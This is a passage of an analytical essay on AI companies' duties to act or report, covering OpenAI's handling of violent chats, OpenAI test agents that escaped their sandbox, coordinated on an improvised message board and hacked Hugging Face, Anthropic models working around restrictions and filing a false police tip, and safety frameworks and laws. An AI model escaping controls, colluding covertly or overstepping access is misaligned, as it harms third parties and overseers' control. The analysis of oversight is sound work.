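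Wrongful visits are also dangerous. Officers told that someone may be planning a massacre will arrive armed and frightened, and the person who answers the door may be in a mental health crisis. Even a calm visit can leave an innocent teenager with a police record and parents who no longer trust her.

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate review would produce mostly false alarms. For example, software might flag 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people who will attack someone. If reviewers examined every account and referred 90% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else, they would send the police 9 attackers and about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one referral in a thousand would be right.

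Whether that is acceptable depends on how many lives the visits save. If visits prevent one attack in five, and each attack would kill eight people, the 10,000 visits would save about 14 lives, or one for every 700 visits. If one wrongful visit in 700 ended in a death, the policy would save nobody on balance. Most attacks kill fewer than eight people, which would reduce the number of lives saved.

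A second review would greatly increase the share of referrals that are correct. Suppose different experts examine those 10,000 referrals and are just as accurate as the first group. They would pass on about 8 attackers and 100 others, so around 7% of their referrals would be correct, and the police would make roughly eight visits for each life saved. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both groups read the same chats and a convincing piece of violent fiction could fool both.

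The base-rate argument therefore supports a high bar for an automated flag, but it supports OpenAI's decision in June much less strongly. If the anonymous reports are accurate, a dozen people debated Van Rootselaar's case and some wanted to call the police. Relatively few user accounts can receive that much scrutiny. OpenAI says it reserves in-depth investigation for "a limited subset of cases", but without figures for how many there are, or how often they lead to violence, outsiders cannot estimate how many false alarms a lower bar would produce.

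OpenAI had an incentive to stay silent, because many mistaken referrals to the police would anger its customers, while a missed attacker would hurt other people. The lawsuits could reverse this incentive by making OpenAI pay for attacks it failed to report. It might then refer almost everyone, because innocent users and local police forces would bear most of the harm from mistaken referrals.

### Between a ban and a call to the police

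Reporting a user to the police is much more severe than banning her, so a company that considers only these two options will often choose the ban. But a ban doesn't alert anyone who could help, and it may push the user to another service. It also removes the company's best way to see what she does next, unless it can recognise her when she returns.

OpenAI has added some intermediate steps. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert if the system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert includes only the information parents need to keep the child safe. In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts. ChatGPT also directs distressed users to local crisis services. Users can appeal a ban, which limits the damage from mistakes.

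These steps would probably not have reached Van Rootselaar in June 2025. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that autumn, and they work only if a family has set them up. The alerts are also for distress, which a person planning to kill others may not show. Telling a parent can also be dangerous, since Van Rootselaar's mother was one of the first victims.

A company could also ask the police what they know about a user, without asking them to visit. The RCMP said after the attack that officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. OpenAI knew about the violent chats, and the police knew about the crises and the guns. Many people who never hurt anyone fit one of these descriptions, but far fewer people fit both. An officer given the user's name could have looked it up and combined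 the information in minutes.

The province claims in its filing that one telephone call could have prevented the tragedy. That is possible, but the police had already had repeated contact with this family and might have filed one more report without acting on it. A call would still have been worth making, because looking up a name takes little effort.

Such an enquiry still gives the police a name, so it needs limits on who sees the information and how long they keep it. It also needs someone to receive it, and OpenAI promised in February to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Under its existing emergency procedure, the company may release user data to an agency that asks for it if someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Governments made 28 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. But an officer can only make one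 if she already has a reason to ask about a particular person.

Child protection offers a different model. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes reports to the police. A similar body for threats of violence could employ people trained to assess them and compare reports from several companies, which would help when a banned user moves to a rival's chatbot. Threats are harder to sort than illegal images, though, because a novelist can write the same sentence as someone planning a murder. A clearing house would also collect intimate conversations from many people who had done nothing wrong.

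## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026: agents that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and separate from each other. Some of its staff had seen agents break both restrictions in late May, almost eight weeks before the company began shutting the tests down.

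OpenAI later published dates and times in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It also let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did but not how staff responded, so they did not check OpenAI's account of who noticed what.

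The researchers also admitted worrying that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. UN officials in Sri Lanka had similarly feared losing access if they spoke out.

### Signs before the break-in

On 12 May an agent in training left a note on a shared internal server, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found it and began to reply, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not identify the team or say whom it told. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats this as much harder to excuse than a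 failure to notice.

The next sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The network scanning could reasonably have looked like the test working as planned, because ExploitGym measures how well models can hack and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for it. The message board is harder to explain that way, because the agents were supposed to be working alone.

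Stopping the test would also have been easy, because OpenAI owned the computers and needed nobody's consent. A pause would only have delayed one experiment, so even a small chance that the agents were getting out of control would have justified it.

The agents used the server so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident, found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server, and took it offline. OpenAI told the server software's developer about the flaw on 6 July, rebuilt the server, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

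According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, though one team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had described it in June. Like the early requests for air support at Srebrenica, the information had not reached the people in charge. OpenAI's leaders knew that agents had compromised a server, which staff fixed. If they had also known that agents were cooperating against instructions, they would have had a reason to keep the tests off until someone could explain the agents' behavior.

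A brief pause on 27 June might therefore have achieved little. After the repairs of early July, agents got back onto the internet within about a day and soon set up another message board. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to tell a person with authority over the whole testing programme what the agents were doing, and that person would have had to stop more than one run.

### From the break-in to the shutdown

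Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and by 13 July they had administrator-level access to parts of its systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It announced the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

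Some agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but OpenAI had mainly monitored such reasoning in internal coding work rather than in research tests.

At 12.03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

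On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

The shutdown began 54 days after agents first reached the internet and 22 days after the June alert. Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents might be responsible nine days after they first ran commands on its servers, and four days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. Most of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection, while various employees each knew part of what was happening.

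It is not publicly known whether government officials heard about the hack before the announcement of 21 July, and OpenAI's report gives no date for telling any government agency. At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's emergency services office said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI therefore seems to have had no duty to file one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

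### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its new procedure covers how quickly staff hear about a danger signal and what happens if they are unsure about it.

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August it was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered the page, a kind of default action that the UN lacked in Rwanda and Myanmar.

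On 27 June, the on-call staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, when responders understood that the activity was real but judged it acceptable. A responder today could make the same mistake by calling an alert a false positive because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI plans to reduce this risk by listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which should cover a message board. It also plans to specify who may pause an activity and who must approve its return. The approval requirement could matter more, since the attack followed a decision to restart.

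OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident. During its investigation, OpenAI made its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, so they should do well on it, but agents may behave differently next time.

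### California's lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served the company with a subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November for unfair business practices and public nuisance.

California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight.

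Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, which included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He added that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according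 to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

OpenAI's own timeline supports much of the complaint. Staff had noticed agents breaking their restrictions, and the company kept running tests. "Entirely foreseeable" is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, since there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI predicted it. But agents had already gotten onto the internet by late May, so it was foreseeable that they would do it again.

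Xinhua reports a more serious allegation from the complaint, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have concealed the rest, or it may have given investigators a broader list that included trivial cases. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the list. If many of the cases came before July, OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as a rare combination of events would be much harder to defend.

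### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Pusateri was right that OpenAI was not alone. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web adds that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. The timing suggests that one company's disclosure led others to check their records, or at least to publish what they found.

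Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday use inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

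In July one of Anthropic's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), as did The Business Times in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

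The police had a good argument even though nothing came of the tip. A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Only the police could check whether this one had, and they could not do that until Anthropic told them about the tip. A company that waits to notify people until it has established serious harm may be waiting for information that only those people have.

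If most of the two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip, the company needs to review its models' actions sooner. If staff knew about the tip and spent weeks deciding what to say, the company needs a deadline for notifying outsiders.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was a broad response to incidents it considered minor, and a sensible one, because the company could impose it alone and reverse it later. However, the suspension makes it harder to test models that will work on the live internet, and it came more than two months after Anthropic disclosed the earlier break-ins.

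A narrower safeguard might not have been enough. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes software that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so nobody has to decide whether to stop the model. But the suspension implies that some evaluations were allowed to use the internet. A model with permission to browse can fill in a police form without escaping, and software that looks for escapes could easily miss that.

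### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On the same day as Anthropic's report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

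The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was how communication with METR was conducted, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

The public does not know exactly what information was involved, which rules the researchers allegedly broke, or whether METR was already entitled to see the material. It is also unclear whether managers had approved similar exchanges before, or whether OpenAI has treated comparable breaches by other employees the same way.

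Both accounts could be partly true. A company can employ people to work with an outside evaluator and still limit what those employees share. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI gave the researchers more than a thousand full transcripts but let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. An employee could break such a limit while doing the job in good faith. OpenAI also needs to be able to enforce its limits, because a company that cannot protect its secrets will be less willing to let evaluators in. But a vague rule about how employees communicate would make it easy for managers to punish someone for what they said.

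The dismissals could discourage warnings whatever their motive. An employee who considers telling METR about something alarming now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved such conversations. If she cannot tell which conversations are allowed, her safest choice is to say less than the rules permit. Whether this has happened is unknown, since there are no public figures on how often OpenAI's staff raised safety concerns before and after October. The company could reduce some of the fear without releasing anything sensitive by publishing the rule it says the three broke and explaining what its staff may tell an evaluator.

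## Rules on when AI developers must act or report

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which link levels of model capability or risk to the safeguards a company promises to use. The first ones appeared in 2023 and were voluntary. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since added legal duties, but most of these require developers to publish or report information, and few would make them stop anything.

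### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

A company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has the ability or comes close. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to run software that blocks dangerous answers, pay outsiders who find ways around it, and protect the models from theft.

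Managers agree to these precautions before they know which product will be delayed, so someone who wants a delay can point to a rule instead of persuading them from scratch. But at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people inside each company decide whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers the precautions.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company. If they justify going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve.

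OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. It requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model at the High level, and during development for a model at the Critical level. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, a designated internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 text, calls its new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. The company tries to act early. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches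 a critical level, and in April 2026 it added a second set of "tracked" levels. Under its February 2025 framework, the company also aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model in that situation. OpenAI's framework sets conditions, including that the company publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

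METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies have provisions on accountability and on updating their policies, but only eight have conditions for halting development.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 required the company to have specific safeguards in place before deploying a model that had crossed a threshold. If it couldn't install them immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

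Version 3.0 (24 February 2026) replaced this promise with two lists. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The other contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. In terms of the earlier rule for when acting is worthwhile, Anthropic is arguing that e, the share of the harm that action averts, is small when a company pauses alone. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

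The blogger Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could always revise the policy, so nobody had a guarantee. But people reasonably give weight to a promise that would be embarrassing to break, and they will now give less weight to future promises.

Anthropic's argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company that stops for two years may well lose its influence, but one that waits three weeks to fix a specific safeguard will probably remain among the leading developers. The new policy leaves Anthropic free to do either, and the company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

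Anthropic also retained some promises that depend on competitors. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match their precautions. Both promises require detailed knowledge of what rivals are building in secret. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

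Two weeks before it rewrote its rules, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out having crossed one of its older thresholds for AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required it to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic had already promised such reports for its most capable models without waiting to declare the threshold crossed, which weakens the suspicion that it changed the rules to escape this duty.

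### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic's current research threshold is meant to identify when AI begins to dramatically speed up its own development. For example, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The other way concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI helped much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

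Yearly improvements multiply, so doubling the pace of progress means squaring a year's improvement. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold improvement in all. Two such years bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if the company achieves that in one year.

Researchers have to work much more than twice as fast to achieve this. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that

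pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same reasoning to estimate that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine. She thinks the figure may now be about ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas first.

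By the time Anthropic observes a doubling, AI will already have transformed its research, so this threshold does not work well as a first warning. Anthropic itself writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

The company has also revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress, a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. On 8 July it specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI. The reasoning is sound, since steady progress gives little reason to expect an explosion. But Anthropic's next risk report assessed its models as of 15 July, only a week after the change. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the wording to get a particular answer, but a rule doesn't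 constrain a company much if the company can reword it a week before applying it.

### The August report and METR's objection

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

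METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader would naturally have imagined a larger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The disagreement about the threshold itself was smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's more serious complaint was therefore that the public couldn't tell how close the judgement was. In May, METR had also found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject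 (METR, 2026).

On 5 November, the same day as its review, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between August and October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, though METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

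Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR's subjective estimate was that roughly 80% of the increase by October was due to AI.

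Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said the details were also commercially sensitive.

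The safety reason for secrecy is a good one, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to address. But that reason applies much less to telling a government body that can keep secrets than to telling the public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

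Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In its filings for investors, it warned on 26 October that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, not on anything its current models had done.

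The day before, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model, while the other statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

Acting on expectation is a strength of the rule. Benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof may have already built the next model. Officials in several of the atrocity cases waited for evidence until they had no useful options left. But outsiders cannot assess Anthropic's forecasts because it did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

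Under its policy, Anthropic must now pursue several projects:

- ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats from staff or from models
- systematic tests of whether its models pursue goals they should not have
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than its outside bounty hunters do
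- risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one external expert

Several of these were already under way, and none requires Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes Anthropic's commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets against which it will grade itself, and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

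The deadlines are loose too. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. It must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. But the November determination was about expected models, so under the policy's wording it does not seem to trigger the 30-day deadline. It is also unclear whether Anthropic now has a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the research threshold. The promises about competitors depend on that definition.

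Governments avoided the word "genocide" in 1994 because of the duties attached to it. This declaration brought Anthropic few new duties, so the company had much less reason to avoid it and may have been more honest as a result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it looks harmless.

OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires it to halt development at its Critical level for AI self-improvement until it has worked out adequate safeguards. But that level is much harder to reach than Anthropic's threshold. It requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic can announce fairly early that it has reached its threshold and then do little, whereas OpenAI would have to halt development when stopping would be very costly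 and it would have strong reasons to dispute the measurement.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets out how a developer can comply with these rules.

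| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |
| Triggering event | Injury or death from loss of control or tampered or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke this | Largely the same incidents as in California | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
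| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
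| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents; large developers need an anonymous internal channel | None of its own; general state employment law applies | The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches |

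Most of these triggers are harms that have already happened. A developer in California does not have to report that a model escaped its controls if nobody was hurt, unless the model deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and a state official said it fell below the threshold. New York legislators passed a broader version in June 2025 that would have covered a model acting without a user's request, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

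The laws do require some earlier reports. Large developers must send California's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed about 10²⁵ operations, so this duty can begin before the model exists. But training computation is a crude guide to danger, and a company's summary of its own assessments can omit what METR objected to in August.

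SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them if they don't. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to match the Californian and European rules, with sections on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical incidents. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own practices. A company that breaks a promise in its more ambitious document may therefore not be breaking the law.

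European fines can be much larger than Californian ones. A Californian fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is 0.002%, while the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. A rational company might accept the Californian fine to avoid an embarrassing disclosure, though it would also have to consider the publicity from a lawsuit.

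California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Engineers outside safety roles who find the same danger have to rely on more general employment law. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list of recipients, so an employee who reports to one depends mainly on what her employer allows. Anthropic's policy fills part of this gap by promising anonymous reporting, more than one recipient, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement clause that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

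### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national framework that would override many state rules.

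An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless Congress or a court overrides them. There is a reasonable case for one national rule, since fifty different definitions of an incident would create a lot of paperwork for developers. But California and New York have already made their laws similar, and overriding them without a federal replacement would remove the only AI-specific duty to report such incidents to an American authority.

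### What the recipients can do

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it gets from developers. It may also review reports from the public and pass information to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. From 2027 it must produce an anonymised annual summary. But the law does not let it inspect a company, test a model or order a pause, and does not require it to decide what should happen after it reads a report. If a developer reported that one of its models was deceiving the company, the office could meet all its legal duties while the model kept running. The office coordinates responses to fires and earthquakes and has little experience of AI research.

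California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, but a lawsuit usually comes months after the event. The state's case against OpenAI over the July attack relies on older, more general laws instead of SB 53. New York's new office will collect reports from developers, write rules and publish an annual report, and the state's attorney general will bring any lawsuits. The bill that New York legislators originally passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped the ban.

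The European AI Office is the only one of these recipients with direct power over a model. The Commission, acting through the office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a model. After an alert or an incident report, the Commission may use its powers, but it has no duty to use them and no deadline for deciding. The UN's Human Rights up Front had the same defect in Myanmar.

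European regulators' powers are also weakest over models that companies use only for their own research, where Anthropic's research threshold matters most. The AI Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and these models may never reach it. Under the Code, developers should assess risks throughout development, but mainly for models they intend to sell. California's law covers internal use, but the state's emergency office has no power to intervene.

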